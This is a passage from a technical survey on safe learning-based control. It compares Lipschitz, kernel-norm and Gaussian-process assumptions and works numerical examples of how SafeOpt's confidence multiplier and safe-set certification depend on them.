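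Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, apply the same reasoning directly to recorded data. They join the sampled states into triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) and construct a barrier function that is linear on each one. If the barrier condition holds at a triangle's corners with a margin proportional to L and to the triangle's size, it holds throughout the triangle. Since each triangle has its own margin, the designer can sample densely in some places and sparsely in others, which they argue requires less data than covering the whole region evenly. So far they have demonstrated the method only on two-dimensional systems.

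### What a large constant costs

The number of samples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a designer wants to know a function to within 0.5 on the unit cube, where each of d inputs ranges from 0 to 1. If the readings are exact and the Lipschitz constant L is 5, every point must lie within 0.5/5 = 0.1 of a sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one input, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so the unit cube needs 5 samples along each side, or 5^d in total. No arrangement needs fewer, because each sample covers a volume of only 0.2^d.

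| Number of inputs | L = 5 | L = 10 | Hölder, L = 5, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,000,000 | 15,625,000,000 |

Doubling L doubles the number of samples when there is one input and multiplies it by 64 when there are six. Controller tuning usually relies on tens of experiments, so even the 15,625 samples needed for six inputs at L = 5 are far too many.

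Safe control doesn't always require knowing the function everywhere. Where the margin is large, one reading certifies a large neighbourhood, and a designer with a good initial setting may never need to explore far from it. But this neighbourhood is a smaller fraction of the input space in higher dimensions. With L = 5, a lower bound of 0.9 at one setting certifies every setting within 0.18 in each input, which is 36 per cent of the range for one input but only about 0.2 per cent of the cube for six.

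Time adds a further cost when a controller predicts several steps ahead. Suppose the learned model is off by at most 0.01 at every state, and the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. In the next step, the dynamics can stretch this distance by a factor of 1.5, and the model adds its own error:

e_{k+1} ≤ 1.5 e_k + 0.01

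Starting from e₀ = 0, the bound is 0.01 · (1.5¹⁰ − 1)/0.5, or about 1.13, after ten steps and about 66 after twenty. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the bound would never exceed 0.1, which is one reason designers add feedback that pulls the true state back towards the planned path. These bounds assume that the error acts in the most harmful direction at every step, but a tube that must contain the true state has to be wide enough for that case. In a later paper, Milanese and Novara revisited their method to look for models that keep this accumulated error small.

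Some methods avoid long predictions. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) presents one that controls the flap of a simulated flexible wing in turbulence. The controller stores transitions that were safe in training. When the wing reaches a new state, the controller blends the inputs from nearby stored states and uses Lipschitz constants to limit how far the next state can be from a stored safe one. In this bound, the distance between two states grows by a factor of at most 1 + T·L_x per step, where T is the sampling time and L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the state's rate of change. The filter measures the state again and repeats the check at every step, so it never compounds this factor. With T = 0.001 seconds and, say, L_x = 50, the factor is 1.05 for one step, but it would be about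 130 if compounded over 100 steps, or a tenth of a second.

### Units and regions

A Lipschitz constant is defined relative to a distance, which depends on the units used. The constant of 5 in the running example applies to a gain rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the original gain ran from 0 to 50, the same assumption would be L = 0.1 per unit of original gain.

With one input, changing the units only rescales the Lipschitz constant. With several, the distance also determines how the inputs are weighted against each other. Suppose a braking margin changes by up to 4 for each metre per second of speed, but by only 0.1 for each metre of gap. If the distance is the sum of the two differences, the smallest valid constant is 4. For a 10-metre difference in gap, the bound then allows a change of 40, although the true change is at most 1. Measuring the gap in units of 40 metres removes the mismatch,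 but the designer has to know both sensitivities to choose that unit. Kostelac and colleagues divide each component of the state by its typical magnitude, which makes the units comparable but not necessarily the sensitivities. Milanese and Novara offer a variant of their method for gradients whose components differ greatly in size.

The sample counts also depend on how distance is defined. If L = 5 applies to straight-line distance, a regular grid in six dimensions needs 13 points per side instead of 5, or about 4.8 million in total, because the corners of each small cube are further from its centre. A constant of 5 is a weaker assumption for straight-line distance than for the largest difference in any one input, so it requires more data.

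A single constant must also be large enough for the steepest part of the region. For the car's rolling resistance, the constant is 50 for speeds up to 40, although 15 would be enough for speeds up to 5. Local constants give tighter bounds. If the engineer knew that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of gain between 0.20 and 0.40, and by at most 5 elsewhere, the lower bound would still be 0.7 at a gain of 0.40, and the safe range would extend to 0.54 instead of 0.48.

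But each local constant is another assumption, and it must hold throughout its region. Kostelac and colleagues recompute theirs at every step by shifting one component of the state slightly and measuring how much the dynamics change. This estimates the slope at a point but doesn't limit it a short distance away, where a narrow dip might begin. They use constants valid everywhere for the theoretical bound but local estimates for the check that runs on the wing, so the check is weaker than the theorem. They leave stronger guarantees from global estimates to future work.

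### Bounded noise

The LoSBO proof depends on the noise bound E as much as on L. Suppose the errors are actually Gaussian and the engineer sets E to three standard deviations. Each reading then has about a 0.13 per cent chance of overstating the margin by more than E. Over 100 independent trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 13 per cent. Such a reading may not lead to an unsafe trial, but if it adds an unsafe gain to the safe set, the gain stays there, because S_t always contains S_{t−1}.

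A generous E avoids this but makes the lower bound permanently conservative. The bound y − E can be up to 2E below the true value, and averaging repeated readings does not reduce E. Repeated readings help only when one of them has an error close to +E, which brings y − E close to the true value. Huang and colleagues therefore find that how fast this kind of interpolation learns depends on how often the noise comes close to its limits.

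The noise bound can also account for small violations of continuity. Calliess uses it to cover the difference between the true function and a nearby Hölder function. Suppose a safety margin has jumps but stays within 0.1 of a function with Lipschitz constant L = 5. The margin can then fall by at most 0.2 + 5d over a distance d, so the designer can subtract an extra 0.2 from the lower bound and keep the guarantee. This works only if the jumps are small compared with the safety margin.

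Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, do without a noise limit. They consider a rover that knows how its actions move it over a map but not which places are safe. Their noise may be unbounded as long as large errors are sufficiently improbable, as with Gaussian noise. To estimate the safety of a place, the algorithm averages the readings taken within a distance λ of it, with an error bound of

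Lλ + a noise term

The noise term shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of nearby readings. The term Lλ does not shrink as readings accumulate, because it allows for the difference between the place and the places where the rover took the readings. With L = 5 and λ = 0.05, it stays at 0.25. A smaller λ reduces it but leaves fewer readings to average. The guarantee is now probabilistic, and it still depends on a known L. On a map made from real Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues found nearly three times as many safe places as a Gaussian process method did, with no violations.

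Averaging reduces the noise, but a Lipschitz bound still doesn't account for trends. Suppose the engineer has exact margins of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at gains of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The margin appears to be rising steadily, yet with L = 5 the lower bound at 0.35 is 0.75, the same as with the last reading alone, because the Lipschitz condition allows the margin to fall with a slope of −5 from 0.30 onward. To exclude such a sharp turn, the engineer has to limit how quickly the slope can change, which is a stronger smoothness assumption.

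## Kernel assumptions: a bounded norm and a Gaussian process prior

A kernel assumption limits both a function's slope and how quickly the slope can change, so a designer can use a trend in the data. Designers make two kinds of assumption with the same kernel k(x, x′). One treats the unknown function as fixed and limits its size, measured by a norm that the kernel defines. The other treats the function as a random draw from a Gaussian process. Both lead to the same formulas for the prediction and its uncertainty, but they exclude different functions, and a safety probability of 99 per cent has a different meaning under each.

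### The norm of a function

The simplest functions that a kernel generates are weighted sums of finitely many copies of it:

f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ)

With the squared-exponential kernel from the cruise-control example, each copy is a bell-shaped bump centred on its point xᵢ. The weights cᵢ can be negative. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. The norm is larger for functions that are large or that change quickly. Suppose the length scale ℓ is 0.2, and take weighted sums of two bumps, centred at gains of 0.30 and 0.35. The sum that equals 1 at both gains has a norm of 1.01, while the sum that equals 1 at 0.30 and −1 at 0.35 has a norm of 8.06. The two bumps overlap almost completely, so the second sum needs weights of about 32.5 and −32.5 to produce such different values.

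The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of the kernel contains all these sums and their limits. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) construct it in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. If the members of a sequence of sums get arbitrarily close to each other in norm, their values converge at every input. The limiting function belongs to the RKHS, and its norm is the limit of their norms. Every kernel has exactly one RKHS, so choosing a kernel means choosing a space of functions. The norm-bound assumption is that the unknown function f belongs to this space and ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known B. B depends on the kernel's scale, since multiplying the kernel by 4 halves every norm.

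The norm comes from an inner product, which for two sums with weights aᵢ and bⱼ and centres xᵢ and yⱼ is

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

If g is a single bump centred at x, the right-hand side is f(x). This is the *reproducing property*, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, and it also holds for the limits. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x). Vignola and colleagues use this bound to certify a first trial before they have any data.

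If a kernel depends only on the difference between its two inputs, any function in its space is a combination of waves of different periods. The squared norm adds up the squared amplitudes of these waves, with a heavier weight on shorter periods. The table gives the weights for ℓ = 0.2, relative to the weight on a wave with a very long period. It includes a kernel from the *Matérn* family, whose parameter α sets the smoothness. With α = 1/2 the Matérn kernel is exp(−r/ℓ), where r is the distance between the inputs, and as α grows it approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

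| Period of the wave | Squared-exponential | Matérn, α = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.31 | 2,981 | 40 |
| 0.16 | 79 trillion | 499 |

### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz constant

A norm bound implies a limit on how fast the function can change. Applying the reproducing property at x and at x′ and subtracting gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

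|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · d_k(x, x′)

where d_k is the norm of the difference between the two bumps:

d_k(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

This is the *kernel metric*. Measured by this distance instead of the usual one, f has a Lipschitz constant of B.

For a squared-exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the squared kernel metric is 2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²). Since 1 − exp(−u) is never more than u, this is at most r²/ℓ². Therefore

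|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (B/ℓ) · r

and f has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ in the ordinary sense. No smaller constant covers every function with norm B. The function B · ((x − c)/ℓ) · exp(−(x − c)²/2ℓ²) has norm B, and its slope at c is exactly B/ℓ.

SafeOpt and similar algorithms usually require the designer to supply a norm bound and a separate Lipschitz constant. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, drop the Lipschitz constant and use B · d_k instead, which works only for functions that the norm bound covers. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, learn the input that produces a desired output and assume a norm bound for this inverse model. They do not assume that the system's own dynamics belong to the RKHS, so they need a separate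 Lipschitz constant to bound how strongly the system responds to small changes.

Rougher kernels imply weaker forms of continuity. For the Matérn kernel with α = 1/2, the squared kernel metric is 2 − 2exp(−r/ℓ), which is at most 2r/ℓ. Functions in its space with norm at most B are therefore Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2 and constant B√(2/ℓ), but need not be Lipschitz. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) collects conditions under which a kernel guarantees either property.

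Conversely, a Lipschitz constant does not imply a norm bound. Suppose a margin has a ripple of height 0.05 and period 0.16. The ripple's slope is at most about 2, so it makes little difference to a Lipschitz constant of 5 or 10. But the squared-exponential norm weights the ripple's squared amplitude by a factor of about 79 trillion. Some Lipschitz functions have no finite norm.

### Functions that the kernel excludes

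Every function in the squared-exponential RKHS can be differentiated any number of times. This excludes the response of a motor that delivers the commanded force only up to a limit, because that response has a corner. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, note the stronger restriction that these functions are *analytic*, so their values on any interval, however short, determine them everywhere else. This excludes a flat margin with a dip in it, even if the dip's corners are rounded off, because an analytic function that is flat on one stretch is flat everywhere.

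The space also contains no constant function except zero. On the whole line, every function in it must have a finite integral of its square, which rules out non-zero constants. They are also excluded when gains are limited to between 0 and 1, because each function in the space on that interval is a piece of a function in the space on the whole line, and if the piece is flat, the whole function is flat. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel published this result in 2006. The same reasoning excludes all non-constant polynomials, including the quadratic for the car's rolling resistance. A margin of 1.0 at every gain has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the smallest possible, but its squared-exponential norm is infinite.

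The designer can easily restore constants by adding 1 to the kernel. The new space contains every function in the old one plus any constant, and a flat margin of 1.0 has norm 1. The designer can put polynomials in the known part of the model or in the kernel. Corners are harder to include because the designer would need to know where they are.

Even the right family of kernels can exclude the true function if the length scale is wrong, as Fiedler and colleagues warn. Consider a bump exp(−x²/2w²), where w is its width. Its squared norm under a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ is

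w² / (ℓ√(2w² − ℓ²))

if w is greater than ℓ/√2, and infinite otherwise. With ℓ = 0.2, a bump of width 0.15 has a norm of 1.26, but a bump of width 0.14 is outside the space. An engineer who chooses ℓ = 0.2 therefore assumes that the margin does not contain a single bump of width 0.14, whatever the value of B.

Matérn kernels are more permissive. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that their spaces are *Sobolev spaces*, which contain functions whose derivatives up to order α + d/2 have finite integrals when squared, where d is the number of inputs. These may be weak derivatives, which can exist even when a function has isolated corners. The table shows what this allows for one input on a bounded interval.

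| Kernel | Derivatives required | Flat function | Corner | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | all, and analytic | no | no | no |
| Matérn, α = 5/2 | three | yes | no | no |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | two | yes | no | no |
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | one | yes | yes | no |

With α = 1/2 and one input, the Matérn space contains every Lipschitz function on the interval. It excludes the square root from the water-tank example, because the squared slope of √x is 1/(4x), which has an infinite integral near zero. With two or more inputs, no Matérn space contains every Lipschitz function, because the order α + d/2 is greater than 1.

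### Whether membership is a mild assumption

Researchers disagree about how much these exclusions matter. Tokmak and colleagues call the assumption that f belongs to the RKHS "in general, non-restricting". Many kernels, including the squared-exponential one, are *universal*, which means that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some function in the RKHS stays within that tolerance everywhere. Fiedler and colleagues agree that universal kernels are widely available, but call membership itself "much more stringent and delicate". (Three of them took the milder view a year later.)

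Both sides accept the approximation theorem but disagree about the norm of the approximating function. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) state in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that, for any set of exact measurements of f, there is a function of smallest norm in the RKHS that fits them. The norms of these fitted functions never exceed ‖f‖ if f belongs to the RKHS, but are unbounded as measurements are added if it does not. The norms are also unbounded for any sequence of functions in the RKHS that approaches an f outside it.

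A bump of height 1 and width 0.1 illustrates the growth. It lies outside the squared-exponential space with ℓ = 0.2, but removing its shortest waves produces an approximation that lies inside. The more accurate the approximation has to be, the more short waves it must keep:

| Largest error | Norm of the approximation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 57 |

The first row supports the view that membership is mild. An engineer could treat the bump as a function with norm 2.4, subtract a little extra from the safety margin to cover the error of 0.05, and keep a valid guarantee. Universality ensures that some pair of error and norm is valid but doesn't give the values, so someone would have to know that 2.4 is enough for this error without knowing the function. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a norm bound of 57, which implies a Lipschitz constant of 285, although the bump's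 slope never exceeds about 6.

A safety guarantee requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which is difficult to get from engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm, including the sum over waves described above, and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. An engineer may know from the physics or from experience with similar cars that a margin never changes by more than 5 per unit of gain, but has no comparable source for the squared amplitude of its short waves. Tokmak and colleagues consider membership in the RKHS a harmless assumption but call it "highly unrealistic" to know the bound. Jang and colleagues describe getting a reliable bound that isn't too large as an open problem.

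### What one exact reading certifies

If B is valid, the norm bound yields an error bound at every input. Suppose first that the readings are exact. Let s be the *interpolant*, the function of smallest norm in the RKHS that passes through all of them. It is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the tested inputs, and it equals the Gaussian process mean μ without noise. The error bound follows in three steps:

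- The difference f − s is zero at every tested input. By the reproducing property, its inner product with each bump centred on a tested input is zero, and so is its inner product with s. The squared norms therefore add up as in Pythagoras's theorem, and ‖f − s‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖s‖².
- At an untested input x, the error f(x) − s(x) is the inner product of f − s with the bump k(·, x). Subtracting any combination of the tested bumps from k(·, x) leaves this inner product unchanged.
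- Choose the combination that leaves the smallest remainder, and let P(x) be the norm of that remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error to P(x) times ‖f − s‖.

Since ‖f‖ ≤ B, the result is

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(B² − ‖s‖²)

The function P depends only on the kernel and the tested inputs. Without noise, it equals the Gaussian process standard deviation σ. Wenzel and colleagues note that the bound is generally the tightest possible.

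Now suppose the engineer measures a margin of exactly 1 at a gain of 0.30, with ℓ = 0.2. The interpolant is the single bump s(θ) = k(θ, 0.30), which has norm 1, and P(θ) = √(1 − k(θ, 0.30)²). The lower bound on the margin is

k(θ, 0.30) − √(B² − 1) · √(1 − k(θ, 0.30)²)

This is non-negative as long as k(θ, 0.30)² ≥ 1 − 1/B², so for B above 1 the reading certifies every gain within a distance of

ℓ√(−ln(1 − 1/B²))

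The next table compares this with the cruder bounds that follow from the same B.

| Norm bound B | Lipschitz constant B/ℓ | Radius from B/ℓ | Radius from d_k | Radius from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.235 | every gain |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

With B = 1, the term under the first square root is zero, so f must equal s. A single test drive would then determine the margin at every gain, for example 0.011 at 0.90, and would certify the entire range as safe. This conclusion is implausible, but it follows from the assumption. With B below 1, no function in the space fits the reading. At B = 2 and B = 5, the interpolation bound is hardly better than the Lipschitz bound. After one reading, the kernel assumption constrains f little beyond limiting its slope.

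With more readings, the norm bound can guarantee a larger margin than the Lipschitz constant it implies. For example, exact margins of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at gains of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 rise steadily, but a Lipschitz bound does not reflect that trend. With ℓ = 0.2, the interpolant through these three readings predicts 1.08 at 0.35, where P is only 0.035 and ‖s‖ is 1.18. If B = 2, the margin at 0.35 is at least 1.02, whereas the implied Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees only 0.5. If B = 5, the interpolation bound is still 0.91, but the Lipschitz constant of 25 gives −0.25 and cannot certify the gain. The norm bound does better because it limits every derivative. With B = 2, the slope can change by at most B√3/ℓ², or about 87 per unit of gain, so the margin cannot turn downwards abruptly after 0.30.

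The readings also rule out B = 1, because no function that fits them has a norm below 1.18. But using the trend this way requires very accurate readings. The prediction at 0.35 is 0.91 times the first reading, minus 2.65 times the second, plus 2.74 times the third. If each reading could be wrong by 0.1, these errors alone could make the prediction wrong by 0.63. With noisy data, designers therefore fit the readings only approximately and use a wider error bound, which still depends on B.

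### The function as a random draw

Instead of a norm bound, Lederer and colleagues assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. In the example with one exact reading, the difference between the true margin and the prediction s(θ) is then a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation P(θ). The kernel's variance and length scale replace the bound B, since they determine which margins are typical.

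Under a Gaussian process prior, a safety probability of 99 per cent is an average over both the noise and the cars drawn from the prior. A particular car could fail in every run without contradicting the guarantee, if such cars are rare in the prior. Under a norm bound, at least 99 per cent of repeated runs would be safe on any car whose margin has a norm of at most B.

After the single exact reading, a designer who assumes the Gaussian process prior and takes the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations gets the same interval as one who assumes a norm bound of √5, or about 2.24. The interval contains the true margin at a given gain with a probability of about 95 per cent under the prior, and with certainty under the norm bound.

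### Why random draws lie outside the RKHS

One might expect a draw from a Gaussian process to belong to the RKHS of the same kernel. With the usual kernels, the probability of this is zero. Kanagawa and colleagues explain why by expanding both kinds of function in the same building blocks. On a bounded region, a continuous kernel has a sequence of functions e₁, e₂, … with norm 1 and zero inner product with each other, and every function in the RKHS has the form

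f = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, with ‖f‖² = α₁² + α₂² + … finite.

A random draw has the form

F = Z₁e₁ + Z₂e₂ + …

where the Zᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The expected squared norm of the first m terms is therefore m, which grows without limit if there are infinitely many building blocks. The coefficients of a function in the RKHS have to shrink towards zero, but those of a random draw do not.

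Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this calculation isn't a proof, because the infinite sum for F converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. The proof rests on a 1973 theorem by Michael Driscoll. Driscoll asked whether a different RKHS might contain the draws, according to *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026). For a Gaussian process with continuous draws and a second RKHS that contains the first, the probability that a draw belongs to the second is either zero or one. It is one exactly when the squared norms of e₁, e₂, …, measured in the second space, have a finite sum. In the original space each of these norms is 1, so the sum is infinite and the probability is zero. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) connects the theorem to an earlier, more general zero-one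 law by Gopinath Kallianpur.

Draws from a Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in its kernel's RKHS. Brownian motion, for example, is a Gaussian process with kernel min(x, x′). The functions in its RKHS are differentiable almost everywhere and have a square-integrable derivative, while a Brownian path is not differentiable anywhere. For Matérn kernels, draws are about d/2 orders less smooth than the RKHS functions, where d is the number of inputs. Draws from a squared-exponential process are infinitely differentiable, but they also lie outside the kernel's RKHS.

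A Gaussian process prior gives probability zero to the set of functions with RKHS norm at most B, however large B is. A guarantee for every function with a norm below 1,000 therefore covers none of the prior's draws. A guarantee that holds for 99 per cent of draws could also fail for every function in the RKHS. Neither assumption is a stricter version of the other, so a proof under one does not carry over to the other.

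Kanagawa and colleagues see less of a conflict. They point out that, under suitable conditions, the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS and functions in the original space can approximate them well. They also show that as data accumulate, both approaches converge to the true function at the same optimal rate. However, long-run convergence does not bound the error on the next trial, so the difference still matters for safety.

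Kanagawa and colleagues state that draws from a Gaussian process prior with the squared-exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable with probability one. A motor response with a corner therefore has probability zero under this prior, and it has no finite norm in the RKHS either. Lederer and colleagues argue that norm bounds restrict the designer to a needlessly small set of functions, and they write that the sample functions of this kernel correspond to all continuous functions. The second claim is correct only as a statement about approximation, since a draw has a positive probability of staying within any given distance of any continuous function.

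### Lipschitz constants from the prior

A Gaussian process prior implies a distribution for the slope of the unknown function. If the kernel k is smooth enough, the derivative of a function drawn from the prior is also a Gaussian process, whose kernel comes from differentiating k once in each argument. For the squared-exponential kernel, the slope at any gain has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, or 5 when ℓ = 0.2.

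A Lipschitz constant has to limit the slope at all gains at once. Lederer and colleagues derive a formula for a number L_f that does so with probability at least 1 − δ_L. For a single gain ranging from 0 to 1, with ℓ = 0.2 and δ_L = 0.01, the formula gives about 400. This is very conservative, since Rice's formula for the expected number of times a Gaussian process crosses a given level shows that 17 would be enough under the same prior.

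The large constant does little harm in their error bound, which uses it only over tiny distances. They cover the region with a grid of M points spaced τ apart and apply the Gaussian distribution at each grid point, which gives a multiplier of

β = √(2 ln(M/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most βσ(x) at every grid point. A further term γ extends the bound to the inputs in between by allowing for changes in f, the prediction and βσ over a distance τ. Shrinking τ makes γ as small as desired, while β increases slowly. For one gain and δ = 0.01, β is 4.8 with a spacing of 0.001 and 6.1 with a spacing of one millionth. Even at L_f = 400, f can change by at most 0.0004 over the smaller spacing.

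This bound is much wider than the two-standard-deviation rule of thumb. After one reading of 1.0 at a gain of 0.30, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the engineer could try 0.35 using a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 6.1 and the extra term, the certified range extends only about 0.025 on either side of 0.30. The bound is wider partly because it holds at all gains simultaneously, while two standard deviations give about 95 per cent coverage at one gain.

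Designers who have a Lipschitz constant from another source can use it in place of L_f. Lederer and colleagues say that simplified physical models often supply one in control problems. The follow-up *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) calls a bounded Lipschitz constant a weak assumption for many control systems. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) again derives the constant from the prior when it is not known in advance. That derivation adds no evidence about the system, so if the engineer chose ℓ = 0.2 and the true margin has slopes of 50, the derived constant will not reveal the mismatch.

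### A fixed car or a random one

The main argument for the norm bound is that the safety question concerns a single fixed function. The engineer has one car on the test track, with one margin function, and wants to know whether its next trial is safe. Wenzel and colleagues consider a fixed but unknown function more appropriate than a random one for many applications in learning-based control. The norm bound does not require the designer to say which functions are common and which are rare, and the guarantee holds even for the least favourable function with norm B.

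Lederer and colleagues object that norm-based bounds contain constants that are very hard to calculate, so in practice users replace them with heuristic values and lose the guarantee. Their own bound uses only quantities that can be computed from the kernel and the data. This is an advantage, but the designer still has to choose the kernel's variance and length scale. A prior that gives steep margins too little probability makes the bounds too narrow, just as too small a norm bound does.

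The prior is the easier assumption to justify when there is a population of systems. A manufacturer that tunes the same controller on thousands of cars could compare the margins of earlier cars with the prior, and correct the prior if steep margins were more common than it implies. A failure probability of 1 per cent would then mean that about 1 per cent of the cars in the fleet are expected to have an unsafe trial. For an engineer with a single prototype, the probability expresses a belief about that prototype, and a failure on the track would not show whether the belief was wrong or the engineer was unlucky.

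## What happens when the norm bound or the kernel is wrong

The norm-bound guarantee covers the engineer's car only if the car's margin function belongs to the chosen kernel's space and has a norm of at most B. A wrong B changes the multiplier β in the error bound μ ± βσ. A wrong length scale also changes σ and which values of B are valid. In both cases, the algorithm runs as usual but certifies the wrong set of gains.

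### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns cause pain. The algorithm looks for the setting with the highest value of an unknown function f, and every setting it tries must have a value of at least h. In the cruise-control example, f is the margin and h is 0. SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings, so the engineer has to replace the continuous gain with a grid. Starting from the initial safe set, the algorithm repeats four steps:

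- It fits a Gaussian process to all readings so far and computes the interval μ ± β_t·σ_t at each setting, where t counts the trials. It keeps only the part of the interval that lies inside all earlier intervals for that setting. Call the ends of what remains ℓ_t and u_t.
- It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
- Within the safe set, it marks two kinds of candidate. A possible maximiser is a setting whose upper end u_t is at least as high as the highest lower end in the set. A possible expander is a setting that would certify at least one new setting if its true value were as high as u_t.
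- It tries the candidate with the widest interval.

If every interval contains the true value, safety follows as it does for LoSBO, with ℓ_t(x) in place of the reading minus the noise limit. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach. Both guarantees require the intervals to contain the true value at all settings and after every trial. As with LoSBO, an unsafe gain that enters the safe set because of one wrong interval stays there.

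### The multiplier β

The formula that most analyses of SafeOpt now use comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who were studying how to find the best option from noisy trials, without a safety constraint:

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

It has four ingredients:

- B is the norm bound. With exact readings the error is at most Bσ, so this term covers what f might do between the tested settings. Each extra unit of B widens the interval by one σ on either side.
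- R limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Any error that averages zero and never exceeds R qualifies.
- γ_{t−1} is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any t − 1 readings could reduce the uncertainty about f under the Gaussian process model. The algorithm picks each trial in the light of earlier readings, errors included, and this term keeps the bound valid anyway. For the squared-exponential kernel with one input, it grows no faster than the square of ln t.
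- δ is the failure probability that the designer accepts over the whole run.

Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only a device for designing the algorithm, not an assumption about f.

Their formula needs the noise variance s² in the regression to be at least 1. Fiedler and colleagues describe a 2021 variant that also covers smaller values and replaces γ with the information in the readings actually taken. For s² below 1 it is

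β_t = B + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The engineer has one reading of 1.0 at a gain of 0.30, with R = s = 0.1. For δ = 0.01, the second term of β is 3.7, so β = B + 3.7. The table gives the lower end of the interval at 0.30 and how far from 0.30 SafeOpt then certifies other gains if L = 5.

| Multiplier β | Lower end at 0.30 | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, by rule of thumb | 0.79 | 0.158 |
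| 4.7, from B = 1 | 0.52 | 0.104 |
| 5.7, from B = 2 | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| 8.7, from B = 5 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| 13.7, from B = 10 | −0.37 | none |

With B = 10, the bound cannot show that even the gain already tested is safe. A second reading of 1.0 at the same gain would be just enough to show this. With B = 20, it would take six readings.

A stricter failure probability δ increases the multiplier far less than a larger norm bound B does. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 0.6, whereas raising B from 5 to 10 adds 5. The designer can choose δ freely, but B has to be a true bound on the norm.

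### Fixing β at 2, 3 or 4

The original SafeOpt paper used an older bound, which in the present notation reads

β_t = √(2B² + 300γ_{t−1} ln³(t/δ))

After the engineer's single reading, this formula gives a multiplier of about 321 for B = 2. Almost all of that comes from the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm, and very little from the norm bound. Even if the multiplier stayed at 321, the engineer would have to repeat the same test drive more than a thousand times before the lower end at 0.30 rose above zero, so the formula is too loose for tuning a controller. The 2017 formula is much tighter, but it still requires B, and its information gain term can be hard to evaluate.

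Fiedler and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may explain why programmers replace β_t with a constant. They report that Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on their quadrotor, the robot-learning algorithm GoSafe used 3, and its successor GoSafeOpt used 4. To their knowledge, every implementation before theirs used a heuristic like this.

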